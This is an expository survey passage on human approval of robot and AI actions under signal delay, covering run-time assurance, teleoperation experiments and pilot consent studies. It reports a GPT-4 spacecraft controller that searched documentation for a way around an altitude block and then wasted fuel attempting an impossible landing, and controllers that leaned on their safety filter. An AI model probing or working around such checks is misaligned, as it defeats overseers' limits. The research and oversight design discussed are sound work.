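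If the machine proceeds when no answer arrives, the operator has only a veto, and a broken link has the same effect as consent. This can still be the right rule for a protective action with little downside. Turyshev calculates that a 25 kg, 5 kW computer cartridge heats up by about 0.4°C a second if its cooling fails, which uses up a 25-degree margin in about a minute. A 31-second approval through relay satellites would arrive in time only if the link was open and a reviewer was free. Turyshev instead wants the hardware to cut the power within a few seconds at most. Interrupting some computing unnecessarily does less harm than losing the cartridge to a late shutdown.

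### Approving a movement, a plan or a set of limits

An operator can approve each movement, a plan for a whole task, or limits within which the machine chooses its own actions. What the operator approves determines how often the machine must wait for approval and how much the operator knows about what it will do.

Turyshev's procedure for replacing a computer cartridge shows why a plan is often the practical choice. The robot first checks that it has the right spare, and the software moves the old cartridge's work elsewhere. The system cuts off power and coolant, discharges any stored electricity and confirms with independent sensors that the bay is safe. The robot grips the old cartridge before releasing its connections, pulls it out within set limits on force, inspects the bay and inserts the replacement. Electrical, optical and cooling tests follow. The new cartridge then runs a trial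 workload on an isolated network before it gradually returns to service.

Turyshev divides this work into ten steps and expects a cartridge replacement to take 60 to 90 minutes. Suppose each step takes seven and a half minutes and the robot needs approval before each one. On a satellite with ten minutes of contact per 92-minute orbit, operators could approve about two steps per orbit, and a 75-minute job would take more than six hours. If they approve the whole plan at once, the robot waits only once and then keeps working through the gaps in contact. Turyshev requires that the sequence not depend on an uninterrupted link to the ground.

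Even when a person approves the plan in advance, the robot carries out some steps only if conditions in the plan are met. For example, the electronics may still hold 800 joules after the power is off, enough to damage a connector or the robot's hand, so a mechanical lock prevents the connector from moving until the voltage is low enough. These conditions replace some of the checks an operator would make when approving each step. They cover only problems the designers anticipated, so a person still has to deal with a bent latch or an unfamiliar leak.

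The robots would perform about 400 standard operations a year for each megawatt of computing power. If 1% of these need outside help after the robots have tried their own remedies, a one-megawatt cluster has four such cases a year and a one-gigawatt cluster has 4,000. Turyshev wants no more than 0.1%, which would still leave 400 a year at one gigawatt. These are design targets for a system that nobody has built. Robots in space have replaced parts under remote control, but they have not demonstrated hundreds of replacements a year on their own.

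An operator can also approve a change in stages. For software updates, Turyshev proposes installing the new version on a small, non-critical part of the cluster, observing it, and then extending it one section at a time. If an update has a 1% chance of a hidden defect and the first stage covers 5% of the cluster, the expected share of capacity exposed to the defect falls from 1% to 0.05%, provided the defect shows up during the trial. Staging reduces the damage from a mistaken approval, though it doesn't make the reviewer more likely to spot the defect beforehand.

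The machine has the most freedom when the operator approves only limits. The operator might allow a spacecraft to move anywhere between 50 and 500 m from another one at up to 0.2 m/s, and never see the individual thruster commands. This is called human-on-the-loop supervision. It avoids a wait before every action, but it requires an onboard system that reliably enforces the limits.

### How run-time assurance enforces limits

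Run-time assurance adds an approval step between the controller and the thrusters or other actuators. It reads the vehicle's state and the controller's command, then passes on either that command or a safer one. Hobbs and Li describe it as a white box that monitors a black box. Engineers can analyse a small program that checks a large neural network's output, even though they cannot fully predict what the network will do. Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying neural network controllers for aerospace use.

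The simplest version is a switch. The program predicts where the vehicle will go under the controller's command. If the predicted path satisfies all the safety rules, the command goes through; otherwise, a backup controller that engineers have already verified takes over. Hobbs and colleagues regard the traditional safe mode as a rudimentary form of this. The switch is effective, but the backup controller may abandon the task when a small correction would have been enough.

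A more refined version looks for the smallest change that makes the command safe. Engineers express each safety rule as a margin M that is zero or positive when the vehicle obeys the rule. The program then requires that

dM/dt + γ × M ≥ 0

where dM/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and γ is a positive constant. In words, a large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. Engineers call M a control barrier function. A vehicle that starts within the limit and always satisfies the condition never crosses it.

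Suppose a spacecraft approaches another and has to slow down as it gets closer. Engineers allow a speed of 0.02 m/s plus 0.01 m/s for every metre of distance. At distance D and closing speed v, the margin is

M = 0.02 + 0.01 × D − v

If a is the acceleration towards the other spacecraft, the margin changes at a rate of −0.01 × v − a. With γ set to 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

a ≤ 0.5 × M − 0.01 × v

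At a distance of 10 m and a speed of 0.10 m/s, the margin is 0.02 m/s and the largest permitted acceleration is 0.009 m/s². If the controller commands 0.02 m/s², the program reduces it to 0.009 m/s². At 0.12 m/s, the margin is zero and the spacecraft has to brake by at least 0.0012 m/s² to keep up with the falling speed limit. When several rules apply, the program solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the original that satisfies them all.

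These calculations are fast enough to run before every action. Hobbs and colleagues report tests on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors in which the trained controllers and most versions of the safety program took well under 2 milliseconds, less time than a radio signal takes to travel from low orbit to the ground and back. The safety program can therefore also make the last check on an approved command, using measurements taken after the operator decided.

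The program works the same way whether the command comes from an AI or a person. In a test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, people steered a floating test platform with a joystick while the program kept a sensor from pointing into a forbidden zone. An older system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, does something similar in F-16 fighter aircraft. It monitors the aircraft's path and, if the pilot is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots since its introduction in 2014. It intervenes only after a pilot would normally have reacted, because pilots would switch it off if it intervened needlessly.

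Run-time assurance protects only against dangers that someone has written as rules, and it relies on correct measurements. For example, a program that prevents collisions will let a spacecraft inspect the wrong satellite from a safe distance. An operator reviewing the plan might notice that mistake, but the program is much better at catching a dangerous acceleration within a fraction of a second. A system can use both methods to cover different errors.

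The controller may also come to rely on its safety program. In studies within the US Air Force Research Laboratory's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) programme, controllers trained with run-time assurance sometimes left it to handle risky situations instead of learning to avoid them. The researchers could counter this by deducting reward whenever the safety program intervened.

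### STARS and the choice of limits

STARS combines these methods for spacecraft that inspect or approach other spacecraft. A neural network chooses the movements, and run-time assurance enforces 14 safety constraints, including limits on speed, distance, temperature, battery charge and the direction of sensitive instruments. The operator is on the loop and does not approve individual movements.

Before the mission, engineers train several controllers with different priorities, such as saving fuel or finishing quickly. The operator states a preference, sees each controller's likely path and picks a controller, or enters a plan by hand. The operator can also rank the safety constraints, change their values and turn them on or off. During the mission, a timeline is meant to show when and why the safety program intervened. If the result is unacceptable, the operator can send scripted commands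 that override the neural network.

Once a controller is running, the operator has few ways to direct its individual actions. The researchers had hoped to let operators shift the balance between goals during a mission, but the method was not mature enough. The operator therefore controls the system mostly by setting its limits. Approving these settings is a serious decision, because a wrong distance or a disabled constraint affects every action that follows. A second person or a simulation could check the settings before they take effect, and there would usually be time for that even with a long signal delay.

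The team tested the controllers and safety program on small drones that flew as if they were satellites. The drones stayed on task and within the constraints despite disturbances that the simulation had not included. The team also connected the operator interface to the drone laboratory, where users could change controllers and constraints while the system was running. The researchers don't yet know whether the interface helps people understand the system and trust it to the right degree, and they plan to study this with experienced spacecraft operators.

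### Language models as advisers and controllers

Other prototypes leave the commands to people and use language models to prepare the decision. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SpaceHMchat, an assistant for teams that look after satellite power systems. It identifies what the power system is doing, runs anomaly-detection programs, names the likely fault and suggests repairs. Its designers call it a copilot because they think responsibility for a spacecraft must stay with people.

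They tested it with data from a ground-based hardware copy of a satellite power system, into which they introduced 17 types of fault. It identified the operating condition correctly in all 50 trials, but an ordinary program could have done the same, since it was following a decision tree that people had written. It was less accurate at naming the fault, getting 89% of more than 85,000 samples right. An operator who approved repairs based only on its diagnosis would therefore start from the wrong fault in about one case in ten.

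Its advice also takes time to prepare. A diagnosis took 49 seconds on average, and the search for causes, the risk assessment and the repair suggestions took just over two minutes each. If they ran one after another, the operator would wait about seven minutes for all four. Di and colleagues estimate that experts would need more than 30 minutes to find and analyse the same information. Seven minutes is a clear improvement for a fault that develops over hours, but it would use up most of a ten-minute contact window before the review began.

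Maranto went further and let a language model control a simulated spacecraft directly. The thesis compares five ways of dividing command between people and AI:

| Arrangement | On the spacecraft | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| A | conventional, partly autonomous software | people |
| B | conventional, partly autonomous software | people and AI agents |
| C | AI agent | people, with less monitoring |
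| D | AI agent | people and AI agents |
| E | AI agent | AI agents only |

Approval fits most easily into arrangement B, where the AI's commands start on the ground and a review adds no signal delay. In C and D, each approval requires a signal round trip, and in E no one is available to give it. Maranto built a version of C with GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and tested it in the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program. The model attempted each of three tasks five times with a spacecraft orbiting Saturn's moon Enceladus.

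It succeeded four times at taking one temperature reading below a set altitude and twice at taking two readings from different orbits. In one failed run, it took the reading at about 147 km, even though the limit was 100 km and the data it had just received included the correct altitude. Today's models are far more capable, so these success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the way the safeguards worked is still instructive.

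In the remaining task, which was impossible, Maranto asked the model to bring back a sample from the surface but gave it no landing commands and blocked any manoeuvre that would take the spacecraft below 50 km. The model was supposed to report that it could not do the task, and did so in three of the five runs. It never got past the altitude check, even when it searched the documentation for a way around it. In one run, however, it lowered the orbit to 51 km, which the check allowed, and wasted fuel on a landing it could not make.

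Maranto required the system to get mission control's permission for actions above a certain level of risk, and the thesis also suggests blocking plans that use up fuel until controllers have validated them. The prototype had neither safeguard. The thesis assumes a communication delay of an hour to Enceladus, but the model could easily have waited for an answer because the deadline for returning the sample was nearly eight years away.

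## Experiments on how delay affects people controlling distant machines

When an operator refuses a plan, or a machine gets stuck halfway through an approved one, somebody may have to finish the job by manual control. Since the early 1960s, researchers have studied how well people can control distant machines manually when they see the results of their movements late. These experiments show how much delay people can tolerate and what raises or lowers that limit. Hardly any of them tested approval, so they are a weaker guide to how delay affects it.

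### Moving and waiting

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) tested engineers' suspicion that a delay of a few seconds would make it impossible to handle objects from a distance. Operators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to grasp a small block with a manipulator that could move in two directions and close its jaws. The manipulator followed the operator's hand after 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds.

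People could still do the task despite the delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made one movement and waited to see its result before making the next. Waiting prevents overshooting. With a two-second delay, someone who moves a gripper at 5 cm/s and stops on seeing it reach the target overshoots by 10 cm.

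Because people work in this regular way, the total time is predictable:

T = T₀ + N × (t_d + t_r)

Here T₀ is the time the job takes without delay, N is the number of waits, t_d is the round-trip delay and t_r is the operator's reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds. Researchers can estimate T₀ and N from trials without delay. For a job that takes 6 seconds without delay and needs 14 waits, the formula predicts that a 3.5-second delay will raise the time to 6 + 14 × (3.5 + 0.2), or about 58 seconds, nearly ten times as long.

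Ferrell found that the number of waits rises with the logarithm of the ratio of distance moved to permitted error, so each halving of the permitted error adds about the same number of waits. If an operator needs four waits to get within 1 cm of a target and five to get within 5 mm, getting within 2.5 mm should take about six.

Ferrell's manipulator was very simple, so the rule might not have held for an arm that moves like a human one. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested the rule with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. To create the delay, Black ran one videotape through two machines. The first recorded the camera's picture, and the second, 67 cm further along the tape, played it back 3.5 seconds later.

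Three students stacked blocks, put a peg into a hole and fitted a plate over a peg, with an easier and a harder version of each task. Each student did every version ten times with the delay and ten times without, for a total of 360 trials. All three used the move-and-wait strategy without being told about it. The delay made the tasks take about ten times as long. Completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, by slightly more than 3.5 seconds per wait, as the formula predicts. Three students are a small sample, but their results agree with Ferrell's from a very different machine, which makes the rule credible.

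The delay harmed fine positioning most. Without a delay, the students took about as long to fit the plate over the peg with 3 mm to spare as with 13 mm, but with the delay the tighter fit took clearly longer. They also had trouble judging depth on a flat screen. Without a delay, they could move the object quickly back and forth around the target until it looked right, but this was impossible when every movement appeared 3.5 seconds late. Holding still during a wait was also difficult because breathing alone could shift the control, and Black recommended a brake to lock it in place.

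One way to save time is to wait less often. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, did this by giving a simulated manipulator a few automatic routines. The operator had to put a block into a hole on a computer screen, and could either steer throughout or start a routine that picked up the block, searched for the hole, or lowered the block and let go. The routines used touch sensors at the remote end, so they did not have to wait for the operator. In trials with three people, the routines had some advantages when the task was difficult to do by hand.

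McCandlish also found that operators did about as well with intermittent pictures as with a continuous view. This is encouraging for approval, because a reviewer often must judge a plan from a few images and measurements instead of live video.

### Steering without stopping

Moving and waiting works for a block on a table, which stays put while the operator waits. It is harder with a vehicle, unless the vehicle can stop after every short movement. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues asked ten people to drive a simulated robot along a set route with a joystick, as quickly and accurately as they could. The delay between the joystick and the robot ranged from 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100.

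As the delay grew, the drivers slowed down and strayed further from the route. Chen and colleagues compared each delay with the next and found the first statistically significant loss of both speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 milliseconds. They also recorded electrical activity in the drivers' brains, and found that signals associated with mental effort changed between 100 and 200 milliseconds and levelled off between 400 and 500. They interpret this as a limit on the attention that drivers can give the task, and suggest 400 milliseconds as the longest allowable delay.

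A test of ten people first detected a difference in the range of 200 to 300 milliseconds. A larger group might have shown a loss at a shorter delay, and control does not break down in this range. The suggested limit of 400 milliseconds has weaker support, because a plateau in brain activity does not show that driving has become unsafe.

Delay gives drivers good reason to slow down, because the robot travels further before they can react. Suppose a robot may travel no more than 10 cm before its driver sees where it is and reacts. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and no delay, it can go at 50 cm/s. A delay of 0.3 seconds lowers this to 20 cm/s, and the Moon's 2.6-second delay lowers it to less than 4 cm/s. The travel time then increases linearly with the delay, even if the robot never stops. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay* derives the same kind of relationship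 for robots on a straight path and reports that experiments support it.

### Delays of one to three seconds

People can usually stay accurate under longer delays by taking more time, unless someone else sets the pace. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (Korte, Nair and colleagues, 2014) tested both conditions. Twelve men guided the tip of a robot arm through eight small gates, with added delays of up to 2.5 seconds. When they could choose their own speed, they began pausing between movements at the longer delays, which took more time but kept them close to the path. In another round, a beep and an on-screen signal marked when to pass each gate, at a pace of 90 seconds per lap. Their errors then grew with the delay, and some could not finish in time.

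Korte and colleagues conclude that the threshold lies between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. This range is approximate, partly because the video link added a quarter to half a second to the delays the researchers introduced. In the paced round, the differences between delays were statistically significant only among participants with experience of remote control or 3D video games.

*Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (Mellinkoff and Bailey, 2017) compared control of a rover on the far side of the Moon by astronauts in a nearby space station, whose delay would be at most 0.4 seconds, and by operators on Earth, whose delay would be at least 2.6 seconds. Two operators in Colorado drove a small rover around a crater-like site, using video to find particular painted rocks. Each made 22 searches with each delay. The average search took 188 seconds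 with the shorter delay and 470 with the longer one, an increase of 150%. In Ferrell's formula, that increase is equivalent to adding 2.2 seconds to each of about 130 waits.

Poor video can also slow a search. In a separate test with three operators and a short delay, lowering the frame rate from five pictures a second to four raised the average search time from 151 to 240 seconds. This increase was almost a third as large as the one caused by the longer delay. Engineers may be able to improve the video for an operator on Earth, although they cannot shorten the signal's journey.

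Delay can make tasks that involve contact fail, as well as slow them down. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2023), one experienced operator used a robot arm to pick up a metal block and insert it into a slot with 2 mm to spare. The operator could feel the contact forces through the control device. The operator made 20 attempts at each delay, and an attempt failed if the forces became high enough to damage the block.

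| Round-trip delay | Force feedback | Block fetched | Block inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | no | 85% | 40% |
| 0 s | yes | 95% | 90% |
| 1 s | yes | 95% | 90% |
| 2 s | yes | 95% | 65% |

Pagliara and colleagues consider one second the limit for this system. The drop from 90% to 65% means that a single person failed five more times in 20 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in eight. The loss of force feedback had a bigger effect than two seconds of delay. The operator steered only the parts that needed human skill. Software planned the long movements between the ground and the slot, and the arm carried them out by itself.

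In 2026, researchers went further in this direction using the simulated lunar link described earlier, with its three-second round trip. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* reports that an operator who steered the arm directly had to move slowly to avoid failure or damage, without knowing exactly where the arm would end up. The researchers therefore taught the robot four skills for attaching an aluminium rail to a mock lander: picking up the rail, lifting it, placing it against the lander and pressing it into two clips. People demonstrated each skill five times without delay, and the robot then adapted the movements to the positions of the objects. Its estimates of those positions were off by up to 1.6 cm, so it used its camera to correct the last part of each movement.

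The operator can take over at any time by moving the control device. But at lunar distance, the command reaches the robot at least three seconds after the event that prompted it. In that time, an arm moving at 2 cm/s will have moved at least another 6 cm.

The operator can also check a skill before the robot uses it. A three-dimensional virtual view shows the planned path with its start and end points, and the operator can drag these points and watch a virtual arm rehearse the result. This is the closest these experiments come to approval, and a rehearsal on the operator's own computer involves no signal delay. The researchers have not yet combined it with a live reconstruction of the remote site or measured whether it helps people do the job better.

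### Talking across a delay

A reviewer may need to discuss a plan before approving it, and studies of astronauts and mission control give some idea of how delay affects such conversations. On the International Space Station, three crew members and their support teams on the ground carried out ten tasks, six with normal communication and four with a 50-second delay. The tasks varied in how new and complex they were for the crew, according to the trade site I-Connect007. Performance and mood were good without the delay, but mood worsened with it, and crew members said they became frustrated when they needed an answer quickly.

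In *Communication delays impact behavior and performance aboard the International Space Station*, Kintz and Palinkas (2016) set out to improve on earlier studies, which were few and not very realistic. The station is a much more realistic setting, but three astronauts and four delayed tasks are too few to establish much. Kintz and Palinkas report that the astronauts also thought the study included too few tasks and too little variety.

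Mavrakis and colleagues report that the astronauts wanted fewer exchanges with the ground, suggested more autonomy for the crew, and asked for recorded, written or video messages. One astronaut expected less routine communication "on each of the steps of the procedures" on a flight to Mars. This is much like approving a whole plan instead of every movement. Mavrakis and colleagues also cite mock missions in which longer delays increased ground controllers' workload and stress and led to failed tasks.

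It is hard to tell from existing studies whether more autonomy solves the problem. In a NASA review of this research, Karasinski (2025) describes Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars whose crew members were in a better mood and liked having more freedom to plan their work. This freedom came with a communication delay, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate. Karasinski also describes a simulated spacewalk in which the support team took a more measured approach when the delay was long, because it knew it had less influence on the crew's actions.

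Researchers have rarely studied conversations with delays of 4 to 12 seconds each way, which crews may face on the lunar surface. The results for 50 seconds are probably a poor substitute, because a delay that long forces people to treat each message like a letter. At five seconds, they may still try to talk normally and end up interrupting each other or answering a question the other person has already dropped.

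### Why the thresholds disagree

Published delay limits for manual control range from a fraction of a second to several seconds. Korte and colleagues found that estimates for remote surgery alone ranged from 250 milliseconds to one second. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks.

| Study | Task | Could people slow down? | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | drive along a route | yes, but they had to be quick | first clear loss at 0.2–0.3 s |
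| Pagliara and colleagues | insert a block with 2 mm to spare | yes | fewer successes at 2 s than at 1 s |
| Korte and colleagues | follow a path through gates | not in the paced round | threshold put at 1.5–2.0 s |
| Mellinkoff and Bailey | search for rocks with a rover | yes | 2.5 times as long at 2.6 s as at 0.4 s |
| Black | stack blocks, fit pegs and plates | yes | about ten times as long at 3.5 s |

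Ferrell's formula has no threshold, since every extra tenth of a second of delay adds the same amount of time to a task. A threshold appears only when someone limits the time or the number of errors. Suppose a job takes 30 seconds without delay and needs 30 waits, each made up of the delay plus a 0.2-second reaction time. If the operator has 90 seconds, the longest workable delay is 1.8 seconds. If the operator has five minutes, it is 8.8 seconds.

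The one-second delay limit that Pagliara and colleagues propose applies to one system at the success rate its designers wanted. It does not conflict with the Japanese satellite experiment in which operators put a peg into a hole with a delay of about seven seconds. The two teams used different controllers and tasks, and a slow, gentle approach can keep contact forces low even when the operator feels them late.

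Finding the delay at which performance starts to fall also depends on which delays researchers test. Pagliara and colleagues tested round trips of one and two seconds but nothing between them, so the success rate could have started to fall anywhere in that range. Mellinkoff and Bailey compared only 0.4 and 2.6 seconds, which can show that performance is worse at the longer delay but not when it starts to fall.

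Some limits rest on judgements about acceptable risk instead of measurement. *On-Orbit Operations Simulator* rules out direct steering of the space station's arm from the ground, yet in its experiment ten novices used a simulated version of that arm to capture and dock a module with round-trip delays of up to 1.5 seconds. An agency may still reasonably forbid its operators to steer a real arm next to a crewed station under such conditions.

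Local autonomy can increase the delay an operator can tolerate by taking over the movements most sensitive to delay. If a robot maintains its grip and limits contact forces automatically, the operator has fewer corrections to make. A published delay limit can therefore be misleading, because the same operator might fail at the same delay with a robot that lacked these functions.

### From steering to approval

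Almost all these experiments measured how well people steered a machine and corrected its errors. Participants did not have to judge whether a machine's own plan was good enough to carry out, so the thresholds show when a person could take over by hand but not when a person could approve a plan.

Mellinkoff and Bailey, drawing on research into remote surgery, advise that when humans supervise precise assembly on other worlds, delays should not be much longer than half a second, so that people can detect and correct errors in time. This limit makes sense for a supervisor who has to stop a movement already under way, but it does not apply to someone who checks the movement before it starts, while the robot holds still.

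Ferrell's formula does allow an indirect comparison. Steering by hand adds N × (t_d + t_r) to the job, while approving a plan adds one round trip and the review time r. If the robot then works as fast as a person could without delay, approval is quicker when

N > (t_d + r) / (t_d + t_r)

The longer the delay, the stronger the case for approving a plan instead of steering by hand. With a 30-second review and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, approval saves time if steering would require at least 26 waits at a one-second delay, 12 at the distance of the Moon, or 4 at a 14-second delay. At lunar distance, the earlier job with 14 waits would take about 45 seconds by hand and 39 with approval. That advantage disappears if the reviewer rejects the first plan and has to read another, and it shrinks with each question the reviewer asks, because each adds a round trip. Including the likely answers in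 the proposal can avoid most of these exchanges.

The steering experiments are most useful to designers for planning what happens when an approved plan fails. With a three-second delay, an operator can probably free a jammed rail by manual remote control, since the rail stays where it is between movements, but could not stop a rover that has begun to slide down a slope. If a system relies on manual control as its backup, the robot must first be able to stop safely on its own.

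## Experiments and surveys on whether people catch bad proposals

The steering experiments did not show whether people recognise a bad plan when a machine proposes one. The best evidence comes from cockpit and drone simulators without signal delay. It shows how well approval can work when people have enough time to receive a proposal and answer it.

### Thirty pilots and a planted conflict

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents each. During each descent, air traffic control sent clearances (instructions about where and how high to fly). The aircraft's automation proposed to carry them out, and the pilot had to decide whether to let it. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or step in.

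An earlier conference paper, Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), sorts such conflicts by where the error lies. In a goal conflict, the clearance is wrong. It may contradict a regulation or another constraint on the flight, or be impossible to follow, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does the job in an unexpected way.

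The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) gives an example from the Boeing 757. When a pilot enters a new landing runway in the flight management computer, the computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which makes the old limits useless. But if the aircraft is only moving to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects it to follow those limits. The pilot confirms that the new runway is on the display but often does not notice that the altitude limits are gone.

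Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look at the instruments they expect to change. This helps them notice when the automation does too little, but an extra action shows up where they have no reason to look. Someone reviewing spacecraft commands could easily have the same problem. A reviewer who approves a command to switch off a heater will check the heater, but may not notice that the same sequence resets a camera.

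The aircraft's displays also made errors harder to catch. The flight management computer's screen shows only about 12 lines at a time, far less than the data it holds, so a pilot must realise that a piece of information matters and remember which page it is on. Olson reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The chance of catching an error is the chance of looking in the right place multiplied by the chance of noticing the error there. If 60% of reviewers open the right page and 75% of those notice the error, 45% catch it.

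Convenience can also reduce what a reviewer knows. In Olson's research, pilots whose system loaded clearances directly into the flight computer and autopilot knew less about their aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft began to climb, some looked for a fault in the autopilot. Entering a clearance by hand is slow, but it makes the pilot read the numbers. An approval button removes that work, so a system that uses one should be designed to give the reviewer another reason to read them.

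### Time pressure, trust and experience

Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more conflicts when they were short of time. Olson summarises earlier research on decisions that may explain this. People in a hurry use less information or examine it less closely, give more weight to the sources they think most important, and tend to stick with one strategy. These habits save time when a proposal is sound, but they make people less likely to look for side effects.

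In a fatal accident in 1995, the crew of a 757 flying to Cali, Colombia, had accepted an unexpected straight-in approach and had to hurry. They entered the letter R for a navigation point called Rozo, but in the flight computer R stood for a radio beacon near Bogotá. The computer turned the aircraft away from the airport, and the crew took almost a minute to notice. The aircraft then crashed in the mountains. The crew had made the original error themselves, but their haste also left them little attention for checking what the computer did with it.

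Delay leaves the reviewer less time to check a proposal, so it can weaken approval long before it makes approval impossible. Suppose an answer is due within 45 seconds in the earlier example, where a 30-second review caught half of the bad proposals. With a one-second delay, the reviewer has 44 seconds and catches about 61%. With a 14-second delay, the reviewer can still answer in time, but has only 31 seconds to check and catches about 51%.

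According to Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), high trust in air traffic control also contributed to poor detection, which makes sense for conflicts that began with a controller's instruction. Low trust in the automation contributed too, which is surprising because distrust ought to make people check more carefully. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation used it less and had a poorer idea of what it would do.

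More experienced pilots were not always better at noticing when the automation handled a clearance wrongly. Those with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were the least likely to notice. Olson thinks they may have forgotten parts of their initial training and not yet seen enough on the job to make up for it.

The experiment is strong evidence that a professional can approve an action without understanding it. The pilots knew their aircraft, and the researchers could tell mistaken approvals from reasonable ones because they knew what was wrong with each proposal. How hard it is to catch a bad proposal will differ in other systems, and displays have changed a lot since the 1990s. But every descent included a conflict, so the pilots met far more problems than they would in ordinary flying. This may have made them more alert, and a reviewer who sees one bad proposal a month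 could do worse.

Distance also removes a second chance that these pilots had. A pilot who consents to the wrong action can step in when the aircraft starts to misbehave, but by then it may be too late for a distant reviewer to do so.

### Approving out of habit

People sometimes rely on automation without checking whether its recommendations are right, which human-factors researchers call automation bias. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes an example from work by Dunlap and colleagues on armed drones. The drones' software proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. The plans were usually correct, and the operators got used to accepting them automatically. At the higher levels of automation, they approved more attacks on things that were not targets.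 Dunlap and colleagues tested groups of four, six and eight drones and settled on a limit of four per operator.

Complicated proposals bring a similar risk. In another study that Olson describes, pilots often followed a computer's risky route suggestions when the computer did not account for where dangerous weather was heading. To check such a route properly, a pilot has to redo much of the planning that the computer was meant to save them.

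Habitual approval is different from the fatigue in Turan's simulation, because even a rested reviewer can approve by habit after learning from experience that approval is nearly always right. If 1% of proposals are bad, someone who accepts everything without reading it is right 99% of the time. A break would help a tired reviewer concentrate but would do little to change this habit.

The approval rate alone does not show whether reviewers catch bad proposals. If ten of 1,000 proposals are bad, a reviewer who rejects only those ten has an approval rate of 99%, and one who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. To measure how many bad proposals reviewers catch, an organisation has to know which ones are bad, for example by adding some itself, as Olson and Sarter did. In a live system, it would also need a reliable way to stop the planted proposals from taking effect.

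### Comparisons of consent and veto

In a 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues, operators each controlled up to four simulated drones. Requiring the operator's approval (management by consent) gave better results than either manual control or letting the operator veto the system's decisions (management by exception), according to the summary by Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that management by consent also produced the best ratings for situation awareness and the most trust. The comparison matters because a veto could save a lot of waiting, and might seem to work just as well if people often approve bad proposals.

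The advantage is less certain than this result suggests. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that a later experiment by Ruff's group found no difference. They also point out that neither experiment separated the levels of automation used for flying, navigation and managing the mission. This makes it hard to tell which approvals helped and which only kept the operator busy.

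In Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, with the four simulated drones described earlier, commanders removed some targets from the list by text message during each session, and the operators had to make sure that no drone attacked those targets. The 12 operators made the serious error of destroying a removed target eight times, seven of them in the busier session. The researchers had planned three opportunities per operator for this error in the busier session and two in the quieter one. If every operator met all of them, the error rates were about 19% and 4%.

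Operators whose drones fired automatically unless vetoed understood the situation best, probably because they had fewer actions to perform and more time to watch. Yet they destroyed more wrong targets than operators with the two intermediate kinds of assistance, who had to arm and fire for themselves. Cummings and Mitchell suspect complacency. They conclude that letting a system act unless vetoed may be unsuitable where a wrong action has very serious consequences, even if overall performance is higher, but may suit missions such as reconnaissance.

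This is sensible advice, but the experiment gives it only weak support. Three people used each kind of assistance, and the differences in wrong targets were not statistically significant. Operators with no special assistance also made more of these errors than those with intermediate levels of it, and complacency about automatic firing cannot explain that difference.

The experiment did not test approval in the strict sense either, which is level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Its four arrangements corresponded roughly to levels one, two, four and six. Cummings and Mitchell treat level four as the nearest equivalent to approval, and its users scored worst in the busy session. But at that level the computer only gave the distracting scheduling advice mentioned earlier, and operators still did the firing themselves, so the poor result does not show that a veto is better than approval.

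The power to veto also failed to stop the US Army's Patriot missile system from shooting down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues explain that operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. Their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they lacked training in a very complex system. If launches had required approval, the missiles would not have fired just because nobody objected in time, but an operator who believed the display could still have approved the attack.

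### Deciding when to step in

A person with a veto also has to decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), which considered plans to let aircraft choose more of their own routes. Under these plans, air traffic controllers would stop directing each aircraft and step in only when something exceptional happened.

No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods created incidents that might occur in one. They brought together four controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher, gave them the future rules and showed them a fixed radar picture with two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft then lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, just after announcing a climb. It was flying towards its home base but might land somewhere closer.

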